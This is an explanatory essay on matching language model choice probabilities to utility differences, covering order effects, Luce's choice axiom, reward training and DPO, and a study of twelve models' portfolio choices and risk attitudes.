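# Matching language model choice probabilities to utility differences, and removing the effects of option order and irrelevant options

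## What it means for answer probabilities to match utilities

A language model writes text by giving every possible next piece of text a probability and then drawing one. When someone asks it to choose between two options by replying with a single letter, A or B, it puts some probability on each letter. Economists have worked with choice probabilities for decades because, under the right conditions, they show how much more a chooser values one option than the other. In language models those conditions often fail. The order of the list can change the probabilities, and so can an extra option that nobody would want. Researchers have begun to ask whether training can fix this, so that a model's probabilities follow a utility function (a rule that gives each option a number for how good it is) and do not depend on how the list is written.

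Matching probabilities to utilities matters in practice because people delegate work to models. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that models already negotiate for people, prepare information for lending decisions and advise households on saving. People who delegate such work cannot specify what they want in every case, so the model's own preferences determine whatever their instructions leave open. They need to know how strong those preferences are, because a small change in the terms may reverse a weak preference but will not reverse a strong one. They also need to know that the choice does not depend on which option came first.

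### Reading a choice off the model

A model works in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it towards evenness. The sum at the bottom is the same for every token, so it cancels when one divides the probability of A by that of B. What remains is

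log( P(A) / P(B) ) = (u_A − u_B) / τ

The left-hand side is the log odds of A over B. At temperature 1 it is simply the gap between the two logits.

One of Buchanan and Foster's prompts offers a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The model must reply with A or B only, and the prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice. With an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, one pass through the network gives both logits exactly. Several tokens can spell the same letter, with or without a leading space, in upper or lower case. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has seven that count as A, and Buchanan and Foster add up their probabilities. The log odds exclude any probability on tokens that are neither A nor B.

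Companies that sell access to their models often hide the logits, so researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Buchanan and Foster put each question to the OpenAI and Anthropic models between 20 and 50 times, depending on the test. Counting is imprecise when the preference is strong. An option whose true probability is 0.95 will be chosen in all of 20 draws more than a third of the time, and that result shows only that the log odds are large, not how large. Buchanan and Foster therefore estimate the model's preferences from all the questions together instead of calculating the log odds for each question separately. Counts also reflect the logit gap divided by the temperature, so recovering the gap itself requires knowing the temperature.

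### Utility and the target relation

Only differences in utility matter for choice, as Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, explains to students: add ten to the utility of every option and no choice changes. Softmax behaves the same way, since adding ten to every logit leaves all the probabilities where they were. This makes it natural to tie one kind of difference to the other:

log odds of A over B = κ × (utility of A − utility of B)

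The scale κ (kappa) is the number of logit units that one unit of utility difference produces, with the temperature held at 1. For κ = 1 the relation gives these values:

| Utility of A − utility of B | Odds of A over B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With κ = 0.1, a difference of 3 would give A a probability of only 0.57. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every utility and halving κ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The size of κ therefore has meaning only after someone has fixed the unit by writing down the utility function. The relation does make the demanding requirement that κ stay the same across questions. A model that always gave the better option a probability of 0.9, regardless of the size of the utility difference, would rank the options correctly but fail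 this requirement.

For example, Buchanan and Foster score a portfolio by its expected return minus β times its average squared return, where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. The average squared return is the square of the expected return plus the square of the standard deviation, which is 125 for the cautious portfolio and 544 for the bold one. With β at 0.0155, the cautious portfolio has a utility of 3.06 and the bold one 3.57, a difference of about 0.5. At κ = 1, a model that matched this utility function would choose the bold portfolio 62% of the time.

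### How the listing breaks the relation

Suppose that a model's log odds of A over B are 1.5 when the bold portfolio is option A, and 0.5 when the two portfolios are swapped so that the cautious one is A. The probability of choosing the bold portfolio is then 82% in the first listing and 38% in the second, although neither portfolio has changed. This is an order effect. The swap changes both the position and the letter of each portfolio, so it cannot show on its own which of them is responsible. Setting the temperature to zero would make the effect worse, because the model would always choose whichever portfolio was listed first.

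The same two options in both orders make up a mirrored pair, and a mirrored pair allows a correction. Suppose that the log odds are the sum of a content part q, which favours the bold portfolio wherever it stands, and an order part b, which favours whatever stands at A:

- bold portfolio at A: q + b = 1.5
- cautious portfolio at A: −q + b = 0.5

Half the difference of the two lines gives q = 0.5, and half their sum gives b = 1.0. Buchanan and Foster use the half-difference, the position-corrected gap, for most of their tests. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same algebra to models that grade other models' answers, but warns that its five-step grading scale can distort the result near the ends. Log odds are unbounded, so that distortion does not arise here. In the example, the content part, q, is exactly the value the utility function predicts. The model would therefore pass a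 test on corrected gaps, even though the order part, b, is twice as large and determines which answer is more likely in both orders.

The averaging has to be done on the log odds. Averaging the probabilities 82% and 38% instead gives 60%, which corresponds to log odds of 0.40 and understates the preference. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on position bias in model judges, shows that the two methods give different results whenever there is an order effect. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) shows how to remove the order effect exactly for lists of any length, by averaging log probabilities over rotations of the list so that every option occupies every place once. This works provided that the order effect simply adds to the effect of the content.

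That proviso is an assumption, and the same report calls the additive model an approximation. A single mirrored pair cannot test the assumption, because any two numbers can be split into a half-difference and a half-sum. If the bold portfolio gained more from being listed first than the cautious one did, half of the excess would be included in the content part and mistaken for preference.

An irrelevant option can also distort the probabilities. Suppose that, with no order effect, the model gives the bold portfolio a probability of 62% and the other 38%. A third portfolio, C, has an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 25%, which makes it worse than both on both measures. The utility function gives C almost no chance of being chosen, so adding it should leave the other two probabilities almost unchanged. If they move to 75% and 25% instead, the log odds rise from 0.5 to 1.1,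 and the model's preference for the bold portfolio seems to have doubled because C was added.

Adding an option C to the prompt can change the odds between A and B. Within a single prompt, softmax makes the ratio of A's probability to B's depend only on their own two logits. But the model recomputes all of its logits when C is added, so the gap between those two can change. Choice theorists call the requirement that the odds stay the same the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

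### Three meanings of calibration

A model is most often called calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so using the word for a model whose odds follow utility differences could cause confusion. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, measuring this requires a confidence score and a judgement of whether each answer was right. A choice between a safe portfolio and a risky one can't be judged right or wrong in this way, because it depends on how much risk the investor is willing to bear.

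In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) state that they use "calibration" in a different sense. They ask a model for one random number from a distribution named in the prompt, and they call the model calibrated to the extent that its output probabilities follow that distribution. Correctness matters only in that the number must be valid.

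In utility matching, the prompt states no probabilities, and the right ones follow from what the options are worth. A probability of 0.73 on A means that A is worth one unit more than B when κ = 1. In calibration, the same probability means that 73% of answers given with this confidence are correct. When the prompt does state probabilities, it means that the user asked the model to choose A 73% of the time.

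These standards can conflict. A model asked which of the two portfolios scores higher under the formula above can work out the answer by arithmetic. If it can do so reliably, it should put nearly all of its probability on the bold portfolio, and its confidence would then match its accuracy. Under utility matching, it should put 62% on the same portfolio. Training a model to meet one standard therefore doesn't ensure that it meets the other, and may move it further away.

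### Three meanings of utility

A target utility is a function, such as the portfolio formula with a chosen β, that a trainer writes down before the model answers any questions. The model's choices can therefore fail to follow it.

Fitted utilities are calculated from choices the model has already made. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", presented each pair in both orders, pooled the counts, and looked for the utilities that best reproduced the choices. Pooling counts is equivalent to averaging probabilities, which gave 60% instead of 62% above. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a model with utilities of this kind is more likely to choose an option as its fitted advantage grows. Some agreement is expected because the utilities were chosen to match the choices. A stronger test is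 whether they also predict choices between pairs left out of the fit, and the same paper runs this test before examining other behaviour.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to general questions about their preferences, such as whether they put truthfulness above privacy, with their choices in concrete dilemmas. Earlier work had found that the two differ, which motivated the comparison.

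Authors define the usual labels for this contrast, "stated" and "revealed" preference, differently, so it is safer to look at what the model had to do in each study. *Utility Engineering* calls its A-or-B answers stated preferences, while Buchanan and Foster call answers of the same form revealed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use "revealed" only for cases where the model must go on to do the task it picked. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses it for decisions in concrete scenarios, as opposed to principles that the model gives in answer to general questions.

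In utility matching, the model answers each question with a single letter, and success means that its fitted utility matches the target on questions of that form. We would need separate evidence to tell whether the model would describe its preferences the same way, or act on them when the choice has consequences. Mahajan and colleagues object that a forced choice reduces strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty to a single outcome. Looking at the log odds recovers the strength, but is less help in identifying indifference or uncertainty, since log odds near zero could come from a model that values the options equally or from one that has no settled view of them.

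## What choice theory requires of such probabilities

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. He proved that choice probabilities must then follow a softmax.

### Luce's axiom and theorem

Write P(a, S) for the probability of choosing option a from the set S. Let T be a longer list that includes everything in S, and write P(S, T) for the probability that a choice from T falls somewhere in S. Luce's choice axiom is

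P(a, T) = P(a, S) × P(S, T)

In the portfolio example, the utility function gave the bold portfolio 62% and the cautious one 38%. Suppose we add a third portfolio and it gets 20% of the choices. Under the axiom, the original two split the remaining 80% in the same ratio as before, so the bold portfolio gets about 50% and the cautious one about 30%. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that the axiom is equivalent to the odds form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

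Luce's theorem concerns choosers who give every option some positive probability. Such a chooser satisfies the axiom if and only if each option has a positive number v of its own, with

P(a, S) = v(a) / (sum of v over all options in S)

*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Let r be any option, used as a reference, and let v(r) = 1. For every other option a, let v(a) be the odds of a over r when only those two are on offer. When a, b and r are on one list, the axiom keeps the odds of a over r at v(a) to 1 and those of b over r at v(b) to 1, so the odds of a over b must be v(a) to v(b). By the axiom, these odds are the same on every other list that contains both a and b.

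Writing each v as exp(u) turns the formula into the softmax at temperature 1. Multiplying every v by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every utility.

When the data contain only pairs, the axiom reduces to a product rule, in which the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Equivalently, the log odds add. If a beats b by 2 to 1 and b beats c by 3 to 1, then a must beat c by 6 to 1. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) observe that the classical results assume data on every possible set of options or on every pair, while real datasets usually have neither, and give a condition that works for any collection of sets. Language model datasets are usually incomplete too, since nobody asks about every possible set.

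A softmax over finite logits meets the requirement of positive probabilities because it never gives exactly zero, so even a portfolio worse than its rivals in every respect keeps some chance of being picked. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that without this requirement, the axiom describes a chooser who first narrows the list to the best options by a fixed ranking, then draws among those by Luce's formula. A language model at temperature zero is a special case, in which the draw matters only when the top logits tie.

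### Gumbel noise and normal noise

Luce's axiom describes the probabilities without explaining why choices vary. A random utility model explains the variation as the result of noise. Each option has a fixed utility plus random noise that is new for each choice, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, with normally distributed noise. In his Case V, the noise has the same spread for every option.

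Luce's formula comes from a different noise, the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Its curve is lopsided, with a longer tail to the right. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a proof that one can picture as a race between alarm clocks. Give each option a clock that rings at a random moment, at a constant rate of exp(u). Minus the logarithm of the ringing time is then u plus Gumbel noise, so the option with the highest total is the one whose clock rings first. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

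exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Yellott credits the result to Holman and Marley. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden based the multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choice, on the same distribution.

With only two options, normal noise gives probabilities very close to those from Luce's formula. If both kinds of noise have a variance of 1, a utility difference of 1 produces a choice probability of 0.76 under normal noise and 0.78 under Gumbel noise. If a beats b with probability 0.76, and b beats c with the same probability, the product rule gives a probability of 0.91 that a beats c, while normal noise gives 0.92. An experimenter would need thousands of choices to detect the difference. Yellott proves that choices between pairs can't establish that the noise is Gumbel even in principle, because some other, unusual noise distributions also reproduce Luce's formula exactly for pairs.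 Once the data include choices among three options, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces it.

We know the shape of the noise in a language model's choices because it comes from the sampling procedure, whereas for people we have to guess it because nobody observes the noise. Buchanan and Foster show formally that drawing a token at temperature τ is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise multiplied by τ to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total.

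### Why the equivalence alone proves little

Any set of positive probabilities over a single list can be written in softmax form by taking their logarithms and calling the results utilities, as *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) notes. The softmax form therefore does not establish that a language model has utilities, or that its logits are those utilities. The probabilities of a model that always favours the letter A also have this form, and in that prompt whichever portfolio is listed at A has the higher "utility". McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that people could use, or misuse, logit models without any reference to a theory of choice.

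The claim acquires content when the same utilities have to serve for several prompts. Take three portfolios. Their utilities contain two free differences, and the number of log odds that those two differences must reproduce depends on the questions:

| Questions about three portfolios | Log odds observed | Free utility differences | Left over as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of all three | 2 | 2 | 0 |
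| Each pair, in one order | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Each pair, in both orders | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Each pair in both orders, and all three in every order | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The single test in the second row is the product rule. Allowing for a constant order effect in the pairs uses one more degree of freedom. Fixing the target utility in advance makes the test much harder to pass, because the two differences are then set and only the scale κ is fitted.

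Buchanan and Foster make the same point about transitivity, the requirement that a chooser who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A model can't violate it within one prompt, because each option has one logit and the logits have a fixed order. Only separate prompts can reveal a cycle. Transitivity is a much weaker test than the product rule. A model that prefers a to b by 2 to 1, b to c by 3 to 1, and a to c by only 2 to 1 is transitive, but no utilities on Luce's scale fit all three answers, because the product rule requires it to prefer a to c by 6 to 1.

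### What choices reveal about κ

Suppose that one utility function does fit. For the portfolio formula, with expected return μ, average squared return R and dislike of risk β, the log odds of sampled choices are

log odds of A over B = (κ/τ) × (μ_A − μ_B) − (κβ/τ) × (R_A − R_B)

Fitting this to choices gives two slopes, say 0.8 for return and −0.0124 for squared return. Dividing the second by the first cancels κ and τ, and reversing the sign gives β = 0.0155. The slopes alone can't separate κ from τ, because κ = 0.8 at temperature 1 produces the same choices as κ = 1.6 at temperature 2. Economists and psychologists face the same limit with human subjects. Yellott shows that in Thurstone's model, changing the variance of the noise and rescaling the utilities to match leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

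Knowing a language model's temperature is enough to recover κ, but what κ means is still partly a matter of convention. If further training doubled every logit gap, κ would double and β would stay the same. The model would prefer the same option on every question but choose it more often. It could be described as caring twice as much or as being half as noisy, and its choices would fit both descriptions equally well. β therefore describes the trade-offs the model makes, while a target value of κ fixes how often it should go against its own ranking. The trainer has to decide how often that should be.

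Even the ratio is not always recoverable. Buchanan and Foster cite Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), who showed that under some standard utility functions for risk, the utility difference between two prospects shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows. A choice probability near one half could then come from a moderately cautious chooser or an extremely cautious one. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by using a formula in which the utility difference changes steadily with β.

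### One score for each option

Luce's theorem is about sets and does not mention the order in which anyone lists them. Teng and colleagues add order invariance, the requirement that every listing of the same options gives each of them the same probability. They prove that a chooser who gives every option positive probability satisfies both requirements if and only if

P(o) = exp s(o) / (sum of exp s over all options listed)

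where the score s(o) depends on the question, its context and the option o, but not on the other options or on the listing. One direction is immediate, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms and a ratio of two such probabilities involves only two scores. In the other direction, order invariance makes the probabilities a function of the set alone. Luce's theorem then provides the numbers v, and s is their logarithm.

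This is a strict condition on a model that answers with a letter. It computes the logits for A and B at the end of the prompt, after processing the entire list, so both requirements hold only if each option's score happens not to depend on the rest of the list. Teng and colleagues' own system, Prism-1, processes each option separately so that both requirements hold by construction.

Utility matching is stricter than these two requirements together. If a model's log odds equal κ times the utility difference on every list and in every order, then κ times the utility is a single-option score, and both requirements follow. The two requirements do not imply utility matching, however, since a model that scored each portfolio by the length of its description would satisfy both perfectly. Passing the consistency tests shows that some utility function describes the choices, but that function may bear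 little relation to the one the trainer wrote down.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. In the version in Rodríguez's lecture notes, people first choose between a train and a red bus, and half take each. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The axiom keeps the odds of train to red bus at 1 to 1. Nobody cares about the colour, so the odds of red to blue are also 1 to 1, and each option must get a third of the passengers. But one would expect the bus passengers to split between the two buses, leaving the train with 50% and each bus with 25%. The odds of train to red bus would then rise to 2 to 1, which violates the axiom.

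In terms of random utility, the two buses share their noise. A person who feels like taking a bus today feels like taking either one, whereas the Gumbel noise in Luce's model is independent for each option. Choices among three options do reveal this sharing, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with normal noise, choices between pairs can't. In the simplest case, all options are equally good on average, and every pair comes out at 50–50 however closely the noise is linked.

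Duplicates are a problem only when some options are copied more than others. In Yellott's example, a person is offered coffee, tea or milk, and then several identical cups of each. Under the axiom, the total probability of choosing coffee stays the same. But if only the bold portfolio is listed twice, Luce's formula raises the total probability of choosing it from 62% to 77%.

Teng and colleagues accept that people break the axiom, and not only in the bus example. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others can attract people to the better one, and rewording the same options can change what they choose. They argue that the axiom can still be a requirement for machines. In the systems they have in mind, other software draws up the list of options. That software may change the list for reasons unrelated to the question, or an attacker may change it. Under the axiom, a new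 option can win, but it can't change how the old options rank against each other. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recall that Luce, looking back in 1977, thought the axiom was strongest as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", that is, as a claim about how one ought to choose.

This seems right for a model that acts on one given utility function, though somebody has to remove duplicate options before asking. It would be wrong for a model meant to predict commuters' choices. Teng and colleagues also exclude questions whose answer depends on the other options, such as "none of the above" or "the odd one out".

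Debreu's objection does not, however, justify a model's preference shifting when a useless option is added. In the earlier example, adding portfolio C, which was worse than both others, raised the bold portfolio's choice probability from 62% to 75%. No random utility model allows this if the utilities and noise of the original options stay the same when C is added, no matter how strongly the noise is correlated across options. The bold portfolio can't have the highest utility more often than before, because it must still beat the other original portfolio and now C as well.

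### What reward training does to the odds

Developers commonly adjust a model's choices by rewarding some answers more than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to give each answer a reward, and the language model learns to produce answers with higher rewards. If the language model were trained only to maximise reward, its choice probabilities would no longer reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, such a model always gives the first.

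The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this theory text treats the penalty as a price for raising the probability of answers that the starting model thought unlikely. Let p be the starting probabilities, π the new ones, r the rewards and λ the weight of the penalty. For one prompt, training maximises

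Σᵢ πᵢ rᵢ − λ Σᵢ πᵢ log(πᵢ / pᵢ)

At the best π, moving a little probability from B to A must bring no gain. Such a move earns r_A − r_B per unit of probability and raises the penalty by λ × [log(π_A/p_A) − log(π_B/p_B)]. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

new log odds = old log odds + (r_A − r_B) / λ

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the same result as a product, in which an answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

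The old log odds remain in full, including any order effect. The model in the earlier example had a content part of 0.5 in favour of the bold portfolio and an order part of 1.0 in favour of whatever stood at A. Suppose that the reward is the utility itself, with a difference of 0.5, and that λ = 1:

| Listing | Log odds of A over B, before | After | Probability of bold, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
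| Bold portfolio at A | 1.5 | 2.0 | 82% | 88% |
| Cautious portfolio at A | 0.5 | 0.0 | 38% | 50% |

The order part is still 1.0, but the content part has risen from 0.5, already the target value at κ = 1, to 1.0. Rewarding the model with the right utilities moved it away from utility matching because the reward was added to a preference it already had. Similarly, if listing portfolio C shifts the log odds between the other two portfolios by 0.6 before training, and the reward for those two ignores C, the shift is still 0.6 afterwards.

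A smaller λ hides the order effect without removing it. At λ = 0.1 the reward adds 5 logit units instead of 0.5, and the model chooses the bold portfolio about 99% of the time or more in both orders, even though the utility difference is modest.

Reaching the target exactly requires a reward difference equal to λ times the target log odds minus the old log odds. In this example, the log odds differ by −1.0 in both listings, so the reward must favour option B by λ whichever portfolio is listed there. A reward that depends only on the portfolios can't do this.

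Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that the starting model passes on its bias even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability widely. In the derivation above, this amounts to making all the starting probabilities equal, so the old log odds disappear and the optimal log odds are (r_A − r_B)/λ. They tested a variant of the method on free-text answers, measuring the divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward. The divergence fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. An exact match would give zero, so the variant came closer to the theoretical optimum but was still some way off.

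That gap is a reason for caution about the formula in general. The formula describes a perfect optimum in which every prompt can be adjusted separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all prompts and is trained for a limited time. An order effect could shrink or grow during training. The formula implies only that there is no reason to expect rewarding good options to eliminate it.

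*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method, DPO, that uses the same formula in reverse. If the new log odds are the old ones plus the reward difference over λ, then the reward difference is λ times the change in log odds. DPO puts this expression into Luce's formula for two options, known in this case as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × change in log odds))

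Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, without a separate reward model. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes this as ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting of a choice model and extends it to data in which people pick the best of several answers.

DPO on one-letter answers also preserves the order effect. If people prefer the bold portfolio in 62% of comparisons, whether it is listed first or second, the best fit at λ = 1 adds 0.5 to its log odds in both orders, which gives the table above. If the recorded preferences always favour the same portfolio, no finite change fits best, and the final odds depend on when training stops. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls dropping the starting model from the comparison a natural reaction to its influence. Without the starting model, training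 fits the model's own log odds to the preferences. With λ = 1 and data from both orders, the best fit is log odds of 0.5 in favour of the bold portfolio in either position.

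## How existing models choose when utilities are known

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster measured how twelve models that had not been trained towards a target utility choose portfolios. Portfolios are useful here because the model receives only two numbers about each one, its expected return and its standard deviation. A researcher who assumes a utility function can then calculate each portfolio's utility and check whether the log odds of the model's choices follow the utility differences.

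### The portfolio experiment

The seven open-weight models are Google's Gemma 2 (9B, meaning 9 billion weights) and Gemma 4 (31B), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B), and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B and 14B). The five closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, all twelve models answered without reasoning first.

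Buchanan and Foster built 170 portfolios by combining expected returns from 2% to 18% with standard deviations from 10% to 55%. To estimate attitudes to risk, they left out every pair in which one portfolio dominates the other by offering a higher return with less risk, because choices between such portfolios reveal little about how a chooser trades return against risk. An algorithm then selected 680 of the remaining pairs for the open models and 400 for the closed ones. It favoured pairs whose portfolios differ widely in return and in risk, with little correlation between the two differences, so that the analysis could separate their effects. They gave each model its pairs in both orders, at temperature 1.

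The utility function from the earlier portfolio example is μ − β × (σ² + μ²), where μ is the mean return, σ is the standard deviation, and σ² + μ² is the average squared return, R. If portfolio A has a higher mean return and a higher R than portfolio B, A has the higher utility exactly when β is below (μ_A − μ_B) / (R_A − R_B). For example, a risky portfolio with a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has an R of 1,000, and a safe one with 5% and 10% has an R of 125, so the threshold is 5/875, or 0.0057. A chooser takes the risky portfolio if its β is 0.003 and the safe one if its β is 0.011.

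For the open models, the estimation is a least-squares fit to the logits:

position-corrected gap = θ₁ × (μ_A − μ_B) + θ₂ × (R_A − R_B)

The first slope is κ, and β is −θ₂/θ₁. A model's logits for a given prompt do not vary from run to run, so any scatter around the fit means the utility function describes the model imperfectly. Repeating the questions would not reduce the scatter.

The closed models answered each listing 20 times. For these models, the fit treats the probability of A as a logistic function of the same two differences plus a constant, which accounts for any average advantage of the letter A. The coefficients are estimated from the observed counts by maximum likelihood. Because the temperature is 1, the coefficient on return is again κ.

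### Six tests of consistency

A fitted β means little if the choices do not hang together, so Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests, each with a score from 0 to 1:

| Test | What the model must do | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
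| Monotonicity | Give a dominating portfolio the higher probability | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefer a to c if it prefers a to b and b to c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds of A to B when a portfolio worse than both joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

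The perfect scores on dominance are easy to achieve, since a model passes even if it chooses the better portfolio only 51% of the time. Transitivity also depends only on which option in each pair is chosen more often. The text of the study gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Haiku answered each of these questions 25 times per listing, so chance may have reversed some preferences that were close to even. None of the six tests checks the product rule, which requires the log odds of choosing A over B and B over C to sum to the log odds of choosing A over C.

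For two identical portfolios, the reflexivity score is twice the probability of the less favoured letter, ignoring other tokens. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, splitting its probability about 58 to 42 between the two letters. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, putting more than 99.9% on one letter.

This result also matters for the order correction, which assumes that the order effect is the same in both listings of a pair. In Qwen 3 14B, the letter A had an average advantage of 1.4 logit units across the pairs in the main fit, but a score of 0.001 on identical portfolios implies an advantage of more than 7. An effect that varies this much between questions may also vary between the two listings.

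### How κ affects the independence score

To test independence, Buchanan and Foster compared the log odds of A over B on a two-item list with the log odds of the same two portfolios after a dominated third joined them. If D is the change, the score for that comparison is

2 / (1 + exp |D|)

If a pair starts at 50–50, a score of 0.920 means that the added portfolio moves the pair to 54–46, and a score of 0.122 means that it moves the pair to 94–6.

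D is in logit units, and a logit unit corresponds to very different amounts of utility in different models. In Gemma 4, where κ is 1.482, one unit of utility raises an option's probability from 50% to 81%. In Llama 3.1 8B, where κ is 0.039, it raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. A model with such flat probabilities can shift them only slightly. A model that ignored the portfolios and always answered 50–50 would score a perfect 1 on both independence and reflexivity. Llama 3.1 8B has the best independence score of the twelve models and also the smallest κ.

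Converting each score back to D and dividing by κ expresses the shift in units of utility, which are roughly percentage points of expected return:

| Model | Reflexivity | Independence | κ | Shift in utility units | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 4.1 | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 3.6 | 0.011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
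| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 3.0 | 0.005 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 2.4 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 3.8 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 2.8 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 6.6 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 2.6 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 4.5 | 0.007 |
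| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 1.8 | 0.004 |

These shifts are approximate and tend to be too low because they are calculated from an average score over many pairs. Even so, they change the ranking considerably. Llama 3.1 8B falls from first to tenth because a worthless third portfolio moves its odds as much as a difference of about four points in return would. Gemma 4 rises from last place to a tie for second. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does well on both measures and has the second-largest κ, so flat probabilities don't explain its good score.

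The shift in logit units shows how much the frequency of each answer changes at temperature 1. Someone who wants to infer utilities from the odds needs the shift in utility units, because that is the size of the error in their estimate.

Independence and reflexivity scores are only weakly correlated across the twelve models (about 0.24), although Buchanan and Foster report that they rise and fall together and suggest that sensitivity to position causes both failures. Gemma 2 chooses fairly evenly between identical portfolios, but its choices change a lot when another portfolio is added. Gemini shows the opposite pattern. A small κ would raise both scores, so even this weak correlation need not come from sensitivity to position.

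Sampling noise also lowers the independence scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which come from 50 answers to each question. The score depends on the absolute size of every shift, so chance differences between two sets of answers reduce it even when the underlying odds have not changed.

### Attitudes to risk, and how wording changes them

The fitted utilities are risk averse for all twelve models, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. This almost fourfold difference matters for investors because, in the example with a threshold of 0.0057, the utilities favour the safe portfolio for Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, and the risky one for the other eight models.

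The utility function explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' corrected gaps. That is a good fit, but a rule that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance would probably fit nearly as well, because the two rise together over the range tested.

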